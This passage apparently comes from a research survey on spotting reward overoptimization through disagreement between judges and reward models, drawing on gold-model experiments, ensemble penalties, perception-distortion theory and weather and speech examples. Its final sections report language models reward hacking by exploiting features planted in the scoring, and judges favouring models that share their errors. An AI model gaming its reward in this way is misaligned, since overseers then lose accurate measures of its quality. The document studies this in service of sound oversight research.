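Although the scores don't reveal the shared error, its size still limits the damage that best-of-n can do. Afrin and Shihab bound the expected difference between the winner's average score and its quality. On a common scale without prompt offsets, it is at most

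√(2v log n),

where v describes the spread of ē over possible outputs. The main assumption is that ē is sub-Gaussian, meaning that the expected value of exp(λē) is at most exp(λ²v/2) for every λ. Large errors must in effect be at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance v. For normal errors, v is simply Var(ē).

The proof bounds the largest error among the n candidates, which the winner's error can't exceed. For any positive λ, exp(λ × largest error) is at most the sum of exp(λē) over all candidates, and the expected value of that sum is at most n·exp(λ²v/2). Applying Jensen's inequality, taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the expected largest error is at most (log n)/λ + λv/2. Setting λ = √(2 log n / v) minimizes this expression and gives the bound.

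For the five judges above and n = 100, the bound is 1.36 points if their errors are independent and 2.91 points at ρ = 0.9. With independent errors, the bound would reach 2.91 only at about 1.6 billion candidates. The actual overrating in the normal model was lower, at 0.46 and 1.66 points, because outputs also score highly by being good. The quality loss relative to the best candidate is at most twice the bound.

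The candidates' errors don't have to be independent of one another, but they must all satisfy the same condition with the same v. Power-law errors, which are the most likely to make strong selection harmful, don't satisfy this condition. Since v includes the shared error, a developer can't calculate it from the judges' scores.

### Estimating shared error with outside anchors

An anchor is an outside estimate of an output's quality, such as a human rating, a check of the final answer or a stronger judge's score. Subtracting it from the panel's average score gives an estimate of the panel's error ē. But if the anchor has its own error η, the difference is ē − η. The same η enters every judge's estimated error, so it is indistinguishable from an error the judges share. An independent η with variance τ² adds τ² to the estimate of Var(ē) and doesn't change the spread.

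Two anchors can remove this contamination. The developer calculates ē − η₁ and ē − η₂ over many outputs and takes their covariance instead of the variance of either. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, every term that contains them averages to zero, leaving only Var(ē). Subtracting the separate part, which is the spread divided by J − 1, gives the variance of the shared error. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true error variance of the average was 0.625. One anchor with an error variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, and two such anchors gave 0.623.

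Everything depends on that independence. Multiplied out, the covariance is

Var(ē) − Cov(ē, η₁) − Cov(ē, η₂) + Cov(η₁, η₂).

If both anchors contain the judges' shared error c, each of the three covariances equals Var(c), and the estimate becomes Var(ē) − Var(c), which excludes the shared error. A developer whose anchors have the same blind spots as the panel would therefore conclude, wrongly, that the panel has no blind spots.

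Afrin and Shihab compared two anchors, reward models from the Llama and Mistral families, on answers by a third model. The anchors' rank correlation was 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If each anchor were quality plus independent error, their covariance would equal the variance of quality, which can't be negative. Unless the −0.21 is due to sampling error, at least one anchor was not tracking quality in this way. The choice of anchor also made a large difference to the measured shortfall on the open-ended prompts. The panel's picks scored 4.0 points below the best available answer on one anchor and 7.3 points below on the other.

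GSM8K is a better anchor because a program can check the final answer. Afrin and Shihab used this check and a reward model to try to calculate a guaranteed limit on the panel's error from 80 pairs of answers. The estimated error variance was typically about 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so all 855 limits they calculated were as wide as the scoring range allowed. They estimated that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs, which would be enough checked answers for a developer to measure the target directly.

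### How many independent votes real judges provide

How serious the problem is depends on ρ. A convenient way to express it is the effective number of votes,

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ),

which is the number of judges with independent errors whose average would be as accurate as the panel's. Five judges at ρ = 0.9 are worth 1.09 votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate across nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be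 equivalent to only 2.56.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Some pairs are harder than others, which makes errors coincide even if the judges have nothing else in common. To account for this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs with similar levels of annotator disagreement. The average correlation dropped to 0.060, so difficulty, as measured by annotator disagreement, explains only a small part of the correlation.

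On these figures, disagreement would have been a noisy but useful alarm. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of them. They disagreed on the other 681, and the majority was wrong on about 251. Flagging every disagreement would have caught 90% of the panel's 280 mistakes, though 63% of the flags would have been false alarms. However, nobody had selected these sentences for the judges' approval. An optimizer rewarded for unanimous approval would tend towards cases like the 29 mistakes the alarm would have missed.

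Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness made little difference, leaving the panel at 2.15 to 2.17 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it slightly, to 1.94. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. The average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the three most closely correlated pairs all came from different families. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 5.8 votes on the same sentences, though this comparison somewhat favors the humans because their own majority defines the correct answer.

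Better models may make the problem worse. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they chose wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

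Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with a stricter measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They take the agreement between two models, subtract the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divide by the largest possible excess. Among 130 models, this similarity rose with accuracy, even though they compared only models from different developers.

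Goel and colleagues also found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. A judge can therefore share errors with the model it grades as well as with other judges.

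More recent tests show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4%, so at least nine in ten of the majority's mistakes came with some dissent, much as in Kohli's panel. The errors are strongly correlated, but complete agreement on a wrong answer is fairly rare when nobody is searching for it.

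### When disagreement does estimate error

In some circumstances, the rate at which two models disagree is surprisingly close to their error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture on the same 10,000 photographs, varying only the random starting weights. On new photographs, the classifiers were wrong 33.7% of the time and disagreed 30.7% of the time. Pairs trained on separate photographs were wrong 34.1% of the time and disagreed 35.4% of the time. Counting disagreements requires no correct labels, so it can be used to estimate the error rate on unlabeled photographs.

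They attribute this to calibration. Given a very large number of trained copies, we can group the images that a share q of the copies label "cat" and the rest label "dog". Two random copies disagree on an image in this group with probability 2q(1 − q). The copies are calibrated if a share q of the images in the group really are cats and the rest are dogs. A random copy is then wrong on the cats with probability 1 − q and on the dogs with probability q, so its error rate on the group is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q). At q = 0.9, both rates are 18%.

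If only half of those images are cats, the copies still disagree 18% of the time, but they are wrong 50% of the time. Calibration requires the copies to be right whenever they all agree, so the method avoids the identification limit by assuming that unanimous mistakes don't happen.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Checking whether the copies are calibrated on new data requires correct labels, and anyone who has those labels can measure the error directly. They tested 25 classifiers on familiar images and on a set that included images from another source. Calibration got worse as disagreement increased, and was worse again on the unfamiliar set, so the method is least trustworthy when disagreement is highest. They concede that the error rate still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement,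 which the theory doesn't explain. Jiang and colleagues had likewise found that the disagreement and error rates stayed close under many changes of image style, such as from photographs to paintings, but not all.

The objection is sound in that nothing guarantees a link between disagreement and error, but empirically the link seems fairly robust on ordinary data.

The link between disagreement and error is much weaker for reward models and individual outputs. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. To know the true preference probabilities exactly, they replaced the human labels with those of another reward model. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error on each pair of summaries was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. Even the higher figure accounts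 for only about 13% of the variation in error. Selecting the pairs with the most disagreement for humans to label worked no better than selecting pairs at random.

They suspect that the members were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained language model. Their models were small by current standards, but *RewardUQ* (2026) reports that variance across ensemble members is still the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty.

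The two results are compatible because Jiang and colleagues' equality concerns averages over a dataset. On many individual images, disagreement is far above or below the error, and these differences cancel out in the average. A developer could therefore have a good estimate of the overall error rate and still not know which outputs are wrong. This matters because optimization favours particular outputs.

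### The condition that optimization breaks

Any calibration holds only for a particular mixture of prompts and outputs, and optimization changes that mixture. Suppose half of the prompts are easy and half are hard. On each easy prompt, the judges unanimously approve 50% of the starting model's answers, all of which are good. On each hard prompt, they unanimously approve only 1%, all of which are bad. They disagree about all the other answers.

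| | n = 1 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on which the judges split | 75% | 18% |
| Unanimously approved outputs that are bad | 2% | 39% |

Without selection, unanimous approval is right 98% of the time, and an audit of the starting model would find the panel well calibrated. Best-of-100 almost always finds a unanimously approved answer to an easy prompt, and it finds one for 63% of the hard prompts too. Disagreement falls by three quarters while the share of bad answers among the approved ones rises twentyfold. The judges haven't changed, and neither has the model that writes the answers. (Such answers do exist: Eisenstein and colleagues found flaws that every member of a reward-model ensemble rewarded.)

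Reinforcement learning can go further, because it can make common the kinds of answers that the starting model almost never wrote. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if, given everything the search has seen so far, the panel's error on the next output still averages zero and has light tails. Repeated training can break this condition by moving the model towards outputs that the judges overrate. To check whether the condition still holds, a developer needs new human ratings or verified answers for the optimized model's outputs, including those on which all the judges agree.

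## Theory: disagreement that comes from a real trade-off

In the models so far, all the measures had the same target, so any disagreement meant that at least one of them was wrong. But people often use the word "quality" for two things that conflict. For example, a restored photograph can be close to the original, and it can look like a real photograph, but past a certain point, improving one makes the other worse. A measure of closeness and a measure of realism will then disagree even if both are exact.

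### The perception-distortion theorem

In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved that this conflict imposes a limit on every algorithm. Let X be an original image and Y a degraded version of it, such as a noisy or blurred copy. An algorithm receives only Y and produces an estimate X̂ of X.

Distortion is the average error against the reference, E[Δ(X, X̂)], where Δ is any measure of dissimilarity that is zero when the two images are identical. Perceptual quality is the distance d(p_X, p_X̂) between the distribution of real images and the distribution of the algorithm's outputs. Lower is better, and the measure doesn't compare an output with its own original. When d is total variation, a common distance, an ideal observer who sees either a real image or an output, with equal chances, can tell which it is with probability ½ + ½d.

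The best realism available at a given distortion D is

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂) over all estimates with E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D.

This function never increases with D, because a higher D only adds estimates to choose from. It is also convex for most common distances. For each image, we can use the most realistic estimate at distortion D₁ with probability λ and the most realistic one at D₂ otherwise. This mixture's distortion is λD₁ + (1 − λ)D₂, and its distance from real images is at most λP(D₁) + (1 − λ)P(D₂). The most realistic estimate at that distortion is at least as close, so the curve never rises above the straight line between its points at D₁ and D₂.

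A falling convex curve is steepest at its left end, where algorithms are most accurate. An algorithm on the curve near that end therefore gives up a lot of realism for a small further gain in accuracy, and pressure to improve accuracy pushes algorithms towards that end.

The theorem holds for every Δ. Measures more sophisticated than squared error can weaken the conflict, but Blau and Michaeli show that none reliably removes it. The conflict arises only when Y leaves some doubt about X, because otherwise X could be restored perfectly, and a perfect restoration is both accurate and realistic. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) covers compression, where the doubt comes from a limited number of bits.

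Perfect realism is possible with at most twice the minimum average squared error. The algorithm can draw one image at random from the posterior, which is the distribution of originals that could have produced Y. Over many images, these draws have the same distribution as real images. Given Y, the draw and the true original are independent samples from the same posterior, so the average squared error between them is the sum of their average squared distances from the posterior mean. These two distances are equal, and each is the minimum error, because the posterior mean is the estimate with the smallest squared error. The draw's error is therefore exactly twice the minimum.

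Often there is a cheaper way. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, derived the whole frontier for squared error and the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far outputs would have to move to match the distribution of real data. The smallest error at distance P is

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)² for P up to P*,

where D* is the smallest error of all and P* is the distance of the estimate that achieves it.

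### A signal seen through noise

Suppose X is a normal signal with variance 1, and Y is X plus independent normal noise with variance 1, so Y has variance 2. The estimate of X with the least error is Y/2, but it has only half the signal's variance. Multiplying it by √2 gives Y/√2, which has the right variance. A posterior draw also has the right variance, because it adds fresh noise with variance 0.5 to Y/2.

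Waveform error is the squared difference between the signal and the estimate, averaged over samples. Spectral error compares only the power of the two, so in this example it is the difference between their variances. The estimate in the last row is a new signal drawn without using Y.

| Estimate | Variance | Waveform error | Spectral error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least error, Y/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
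| Rescaled, Y/√2 | 1 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Posterior draw | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unrelated draw | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |

Y/2 has the lowest waveform error but the highest spectral error. The other three tie on spectral error, even though one of them is unrelated to the signal.

For normal variables with mean zero, the Wasserstein-2 distance is the difference between their standard deviations, which is 0.29 for Y/2. The formula of Freirich and colleagues then gives an error of 0.50 + 0.29² = 0.59 at perfect realism, so the rescaled estimate is on the frontier. The posterior draw is not on the frontier because it has the same realism but 0.41 more error. The average of Y/2 and Y/√2 is also on the frontier, and it restores half of the missing standard deviation at an error of 0.52.

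Suppose a developer starts from Y/√2 and trains on waveform error. Training shrinks the output to Y/2. The waveform error improves by 0.09 while the spectral error rises from 0 to 0.50, which triggers any alarm based on a worsening held-out measure. But the optimizer has not exploited a flaw in the waveform error, and it has not destroyed any information, since multiplying the output by √2 restores the original.

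### Waveform and spectrum in speech

The same shrinking happens in speech. Software commonly splits a recording into short time slices and frequency bands. The sound in each band of each slice has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where it is in its cycle), which can be drawn as the length and direction of an arrow. Phase is hard to recover from a noisy recording. Wang, Wichern and Le Roux (2021), in *On The Compensation Between Magnitude and Phase in Speech Separation*, point out that if the estimated direction is wrong by an angle θ, the arrow in that direction closest to the true one is only cos θ times as long. That is half the length at 60° and zero at 90° or more. A model trained to minimize waveform error therefore learns to make sounds too quiet when their phase is uncertain.

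Adding magnitude error to the training of one speech-denoising model lowered its scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio from 9.1 to 8.6 decibels but raised its PESQ score from 2.49 to 2.92. The trade-off was much more extreme in a second model, which reached 7.7 decibels and a PESQ of 2.20 when trained on waveform error alone. When trained on magnitude error alone, it fell to −9.1 decibels, worse than the unprocessed noisy recording at −2.7, but its PESQ was 2.67. The distortion ratio is very sensitive to small timing shifts that people hardly hear.

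On a harder task, separating two speakers, the same switch lowered that type of model's score from 4.2 to −4.2 decibels but cut a speech recognizer's word error rate from 47.5% to 37.9%. This is decent evidence that the speech was still usable, though the recognizer isn't a neutral test because it works from magnitudes.

### Blurred weather forecasts

Machine-learned weather models trained on squared error produce maps that are smoother than real weather. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, explain this with a short calculation. If the true value has variance 1, and the forecast has standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the truth, the expected squared error is

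σ² + 1 − 2σρ,

which is smallest at σ = ρ. A forecast with a correlation of 0.5 should therefore show only half of the natural variability. Keeping all of it multiplies the error by 2/(1 + ρ), which adds 5% at ρ = 0.9, 33% at ρ = 0.5 and 100% at ρ = 0. The incentive to blur is strongest where the model can predict least, which generally means fine detail and later days.

Meteorologists call the mechanism the double penalty because a storm forecast in the wrong place counts once as a missed storm and once as a false one. According to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a wave-like pattern with amplitude A that is displaced by a phase angle φ has a squared error of A²(1 − cos φ). Leaving the pattern out gives an error of A²/2, which is lower once the displacement exceeds a sixth of a wavelength. For a storm pattern with a wavelength of 200 km, a forecast that is 50 km off has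 twice the error of a forecast with no storm. The same displacement of a planetary wave 8,000 km long gives an error of less than a thousandth of A².

The blur that average error hides is visible in a power spectrum, which shows how much variance a map contains at each wavelength. Subich and colleagues found that five-day forecasts from GraphCast, a machine-learned global model with grid points about 28 km apart, were already missing a quarter of the energy at a wavelength of 1,250 km. Newer models also blur. In *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026), smoothing became significant below 100 km and grew between the first and third hours, while the spectrum of a physics-based model barely changed. *AICON* (2026) reports that medium-scale activity decreased over the first 24 hours of a forecast in a machine-learned operational model but increased in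 its physics-based counterpart.

The blur appears early in training, which makes it awkward to use as a warning. Subich and colleagues tracked how a coarser version of GraphCast handled temperature patterns about 400 km long during training. The model learned to smooth these patterns before it learned to predict them, then partly sharpened them again as its predictions improved. An alarm based on the spectrum would have gone off near the start of the run, before the model had made most of its progress.

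### Losses designed to keep the detail

At each wavelength, squared error splits into two terms. The first is the squared difference between the amplitudes of forecast and truth. The second is twice the product of the amplitudes, multiplied by one minus their coherence (the correlation at that wavelength). A model can reduce the second term just by shrinking its forecast's amplitude. Subich and colleagues prevented this by replacing the product of the amplitudes with the larger of the two powers. In the example above, the rescaled estimate Y/√2 has the lowest new loss, at 0.59, compared with 0.67 for Y/2 and 1.00 for the posterior draw.

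Fine-tuning GraphCast on this loss improved its effective resolution from 1,250 to 160 km. The original model made tropical cyclones too weak, increasingly so at longer range. The new version largely corrected this and located the storms just as well. At wavelengths below 160 km, its longer forecasts had too much energy instead of too little.

Such losses reduce accuracy by varying amounts. Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) found in *FastNet* that a similar spectral loss and a loss on horizontal gradients could each slightly worsen the average error when used alone. A model trained on both together had almost the same error as one trained on squared error, with a much better spectrum. This is consistent with the theorem. Near the point of least error on the frontier, a small increase in error brings a large gain in realism, as the halfway estimate in the example showed. The model trained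 on squared error also may not have been on the frontier.

Chappell, Arana and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models*, tested a loss that compares forecast and truth by scale and location together, in a model with a 1.5 km grid over the UK. The model trained with this loss generally had slightly higher pointwise error than one trained on squared error, particularly for rain, but it did better on a score that tolerates small displacements, and its spectra were much closer to reality. It still underestimated the heaviest rain.

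The size of the trade-off can also depend on how predictable the weather is. *ForeSay* (2026), a study of short-range rain forecasts, accepted a 6.8% higher probabilistic error on Swedish radar data for a 37.9% better score on heavy rain. On its other datasets, the error rose by at most 0.3%. In the first ten minutes, when rain has hardly moved, its model had the lowest error of all the methods compared. This fits the theorem, since the trade-off is small when the outcome is nearly certain.

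Apple's FitzRoy comes closest to having both skill and realism. Sener, Avati and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion*, first trained it to generate realistic rain maps and then used reinforcement learning to raise its forecasting skill. It matched or beat leading models up to 24 hours ahead, and its power spectrum stayed close to that of radar observations. So strong pressure on a skill score need not worsen a held-out measure of realism. The reward helped, though, because it also depended on whether heavy rain occurred as often in the forecasts as in reality, which penalized blurred maps.

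### Telling a trade-off from overoptimization

A system's position relative to the frontier shows whether the disagreement was avoidable. Blau and Michaeli say that one algorithm dominates another if it is both more accurate and more realistic. They plotted 16 algorithms that enlarge images fourfold and found a region that none reached. Near that region, accuracy and realism were negatively correlated, but farther away they could improve together. A falling correlation between two measures may therefore mean that systems have improved enough to approach the limit.

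Whether the disagreement is harmful depends on what people want. If forecasters need realistic storms, moving from Y/√2 to Y/2 makes them less realistic while the training measure improves. This is overoptimization, even though both estimates lie on the frontier and neither measure is faulty. The remedy is to give realism more weight, whereas a system far from the frontier could improve on both measures.

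For squared error, the trade-off explains missing variance only until the ratio of the forecast's amplitude to the true amplitude falls to the coherence. Subich and colleagues found that the ratio and the coherence tracked each other closely during training. Blurring beyond that point suggests another cause, as does excess variance, which squared error never favours. Chappell and colleagues found excess power in their squared-error model at wavelengths that matched its internal mesh, and the new loss removed or strongly suppressed it. One of the satellite models in the GOES-East study smoothed more than its sibling and also added spurious noise at around 50 km.

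Outside such cases, nobody knows exactly where the frontier is. Freirich and colleagues estimated it for 12 image-enlarging algorithms by assuming that the most accurate one had the lowest possible error. They then averaged its outputs, pixel by pixel, with those of a more realistic algorithm. The mixtures came closer to the estimated frontier than the tested algorithms did. One mixture had practically the same error as an established method (18.15 against 18.09) and was more realistic, so the trade-off could not fully explain that method's lack of realism. Developers who have one accurate system and one realistic one can run the same check with little effort. Finding no better mixture is only weak evidence that the systems are at the frontier, since a new training method may still beat both, as happened in weather forecasting.

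The realism measure may itself be a poor stand-in. *AirCast-SR* (2026) uses the perception-distortion trade-off to explain why its detailed weather maps can have a lower pointwise correlation than those of a physics-based model. The explanation may be right, but a less accurate model would also have a lower correlation. A good spectrum can't rule out lower accuracy, because even the unrelated draw in the table had a perfect spectrum.

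Forecasts can also lose detail because the training score barely measures it. Probabilistic models represent uncertainty by producing many alternative forecasts, so they don't need to blur each one. Even so, *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) found that training scores computed at a single scale left small-scale variability poorly constrained. Making the scores sensitive to several scales substantially improved this variability.

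That leaves human preference, which differs between uses. Blau and Michaeli note that medical imaging may require accuracy where other applications favour realism. Human preferences are also expensive to collect, and the size of a disagreement between metrics can't replace them. In the PESQ experiment by de Oliveira and colleagues, listeners' preferences agreed with the signal-to-distortion ratio. A similar ratio fell even further in Wang and colleagues' second model, but they ran no listening test, so it is unknown whether people would have minded.

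## Experiments in which the true score is known

Researchers can judge whether a warning was right only if they know when the true score began to fall, so they have built experiments in which the true score is known. In some, a gold model replaces the human raters. In others, a program checks the answers, or the researchers plant a flaw in the training measure and watch the model exploit it.

### The gold-model experiments

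In 2022, Gao and colleagues ran an experiment that became the template for later ones. Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then trained a language model to score well on one of the smaller models, and scored the same outputs with the gold model without letting it influence the optimization.

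The gold scores followed two simple curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's gold score to zero. The gold score is then

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α sets how much the gold score gains from early optimization, and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. Both constants depend on the optimization method, the size of the reward model and its training data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit the data up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimized against further before the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the gold score would have kept rising if the only problem were simple independent noise.

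Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If we measure distance and score relative to the peak, the constants drop out:

| Distance d relative to the peak | Best-of-n: share of peak gold score | Reinforcement learning: share of peak gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 98% |
| 1.2 | 96% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
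| 2 | 0% | 61% |

On these curves, a slightly late alarm loses very little of the gold score. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Stopping training 20% after the peak therefore loses about 2% of the best gold score, while stopping halfway to the peak loses 15%. This tolerance for delay depends on the smooth decline in these experiments and wouldn't apply where harm sets in abruptly.

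The gold score can also stand in for a held-out measure that never errs. Even then, no single gap between the training measure and the gold score marks the gold score's peak. Reinforcement learning at first had a wider gap than best-of-n for the same gold score but later reached a higher peak, so a threshold taken from best-of-n could stop it too soon. At the same KL divergence, a KL penalty also widened the gap by raising the training measure without improving the gold score. A larger language model, by contrast, had almost the same gap and peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

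After an alarm, the developer can collect fresh labels, train a new reward model and continue the run. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a total distance d into k equal stages, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by βd log k, assuming that the constants stay the same and that distances add up.

### Ensembles as a brake

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) made disagreement between reward models part of the experiment. They trained an ensemble of five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. A model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold scores. Gao and colleagues had used noise-free labels, but human annotators often disagree, so Coste and colleagues also ran a version with 25% of the labels reversed.

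They compared three ways of turning the five scores into one training measure. Mean optimization uses the average, and worst-case optimization uses the lowest score. The variance-penalized objective is

mean − λ × variance,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose all five reward models give answer A a score of 3, while four of them give answer B a score of 4 and the fifth gives it 0. The mean favours B, by 3.2 to 3. Worst-case optimization gives B a score of 0, and the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 gives it 1.9, so both favour A.

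The worst-case and variance-penalized objectives showed no overoptimization under best-of-n with n up to 12,500, with or without label noise. The mean objective did overoptimize when the labels were noisy. Final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and variance-penalized objectives reduced it but didn't eliminate it. With a small KL penalty (a weight of 0.01), both objectives prevented it without a notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent it, and its performance suffered considerably.

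Later researchers tried to build ensembles that use fewer computing resources. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, used one shared network with three separate scoring layers and took the lowest score. The gold scores were similar to those from three complete reward models. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, attached several small trainable modules to one network. The modules' scores were too alike to give a good estimate of uncertainty, so the team added a training term that makes the modules differ more.

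*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) offers a theory for such penalties. It replaces the single reward score with a probability distribution and guards against errors in that distribution. One way to do this is to find the alternative distribution that minimizes the average score plus τ times the KL divergence from the original. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, the minimum is μ − v/(2τ), which is the variance-penalized objective with λ = 1/(2τ).

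All these methods lower the reward for disputed outputs throughout training. Their success doesn't show that a developer could have used a rise in disagreement to decide when to stop. A penalty only has to help on average. Penalizing a good answer by mistake loses a little reward, whereas a false alarm may end a healthy run. Ahmed and colleagues found that the lowest of their three scores was a miscalibrated predictor of preferences but still worked well as a penalty. Part of the methods' benefit may also come from something other than disagreement, since even the plain mean usually did better than a single reward model.

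Penalizing disagreement during optimization may make it less useful as a warning sign. With noisy labels, Coste and colleagues found that the ensemble's variance grew about 2.5-fold during reinforcement learning on the mean reward, but only about 20% when the variance was penalized. A nearly flat variance could mean that the outputs have stayed similar to the reward models' training data, or that the optimizer has moved towards errors that all five reward models share.

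### Does ensemble variance rise before the gold score peaks?

The growth in variance under mean optimization is encouraging. Selecting on a panel's average left the spread unchanged in the normal model of best-of-n, so reinforcement learning must have produced outputs on which the reward models' separate errors were larger. The variance almost tripled with clean labels, but it started much higher with noisy ones, so a fixed threshold that suits one dataset could trigger an alarm at the first step on another. Coste and colleagues also plotted the variance only over training, without relating it to when the gold score peaked.

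No study appears to have measured how long before the gold score's peak an ensemble's variance crosses a preset threshold. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They used a gold model with 13 billion parameters, saved outputs every 10 training steps, and plotted the ensemble's variance alongside the gold score and the training measure.

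On TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries, the variance among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise steadily as the training measure diverged from the gold score. Adding two more models didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suspect that reward models of this size hadn't learned the preferences well enough.

Their own method needs only one reward model. It estimates uncertainty as

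U = b√(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where e is the list of numbers that represents an output in the reward model's last layer, M summarizes the same lists for the training answers, and b is a constant. U is large when an output is unlike the answers that the reward model learned from. On both TL;DR and a set of assistant conversations, U generally rose as the gap between the training measure and the gold score widened.

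That result is useful, but it is weak evidence about timing, because any quantity that climbs throughout training, even the step count, will correlate with a gap that also climbs. Zhang and colleagues set no alarm threshold, so their experiment provides no lead time or false alarm count.

They also compared the two signals as training penalties, using reward models trained on human preferences. GPT-4 and humans graded the results. On TL;DR, the model trained with a penalty on U won 64% of comparisons against the model trained with a penalty on ensemble variance, and lost 26%. On the conversations, it won 39.5% and lost 31%. This fits the ensemble's weak signal on TL;DR, but the ensemble's members were also smaller than the reward model used to compute U, which may account for some of the difference.

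Experiments with checkable answers don't need a gold model, but so far they haven't settled the question either. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on GSM8K school mathematics problems and tracked the share of correct answers. The training measure was the average of three small reward models. They compared three versions of the model, which earlier training had kept close to its original behaviour to different degrees. Average disagreement in the three conditions was 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09, while their measure of cumulative damage was 31, 43 and 146. Between the second and third conditions, damage more than tripled but disagreement rose by only 3%.

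The damage figures are doubtful. They come from a gap that divides each score by its starting value, so a starting value near zero can make the gap huge. In one condition it reached about −3 million. The study describes the correlation between disagreement and the gap only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest". These results are therefore weak evidence for or against using disagreement as an alarm.

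### Planting a flaw in the judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes CHERRL, a test environment in which the researchers deliberately plant a flaw in the scoring. One judge grades each answer against a list of criteria. A second judge checks only for a chosen feature, such as an answer praising itself, and adds 0.5 to the score if it finds that feature. The model trains on the sum, while the researchers record the first judge's clean score separately.

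Four features were planted, one at a time, in an instruction-following task and a medical task, for a total of eight runs. The model learned to exploit the feature in six of them. In the other two it didn't, perhaps because the feature was too rare at the start of training for the model to discover it.

The onset of hacking was defined as the first step at which two signals both exceeded their thresholds: the gap between the training score and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the feature. The onset reported for each run is the most common result from 12 pairs of thresholds. Onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. In one run, all 12 results fell within 4 steps of one another, but in another they ranged from step 301 to step 443, so that run had no single onset to compare a warning with.

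Features that tended to accompany good answers early in training generally became established sooner. This makes early warning harder, because the flaws that leave the least time to react also look most like real improvement.

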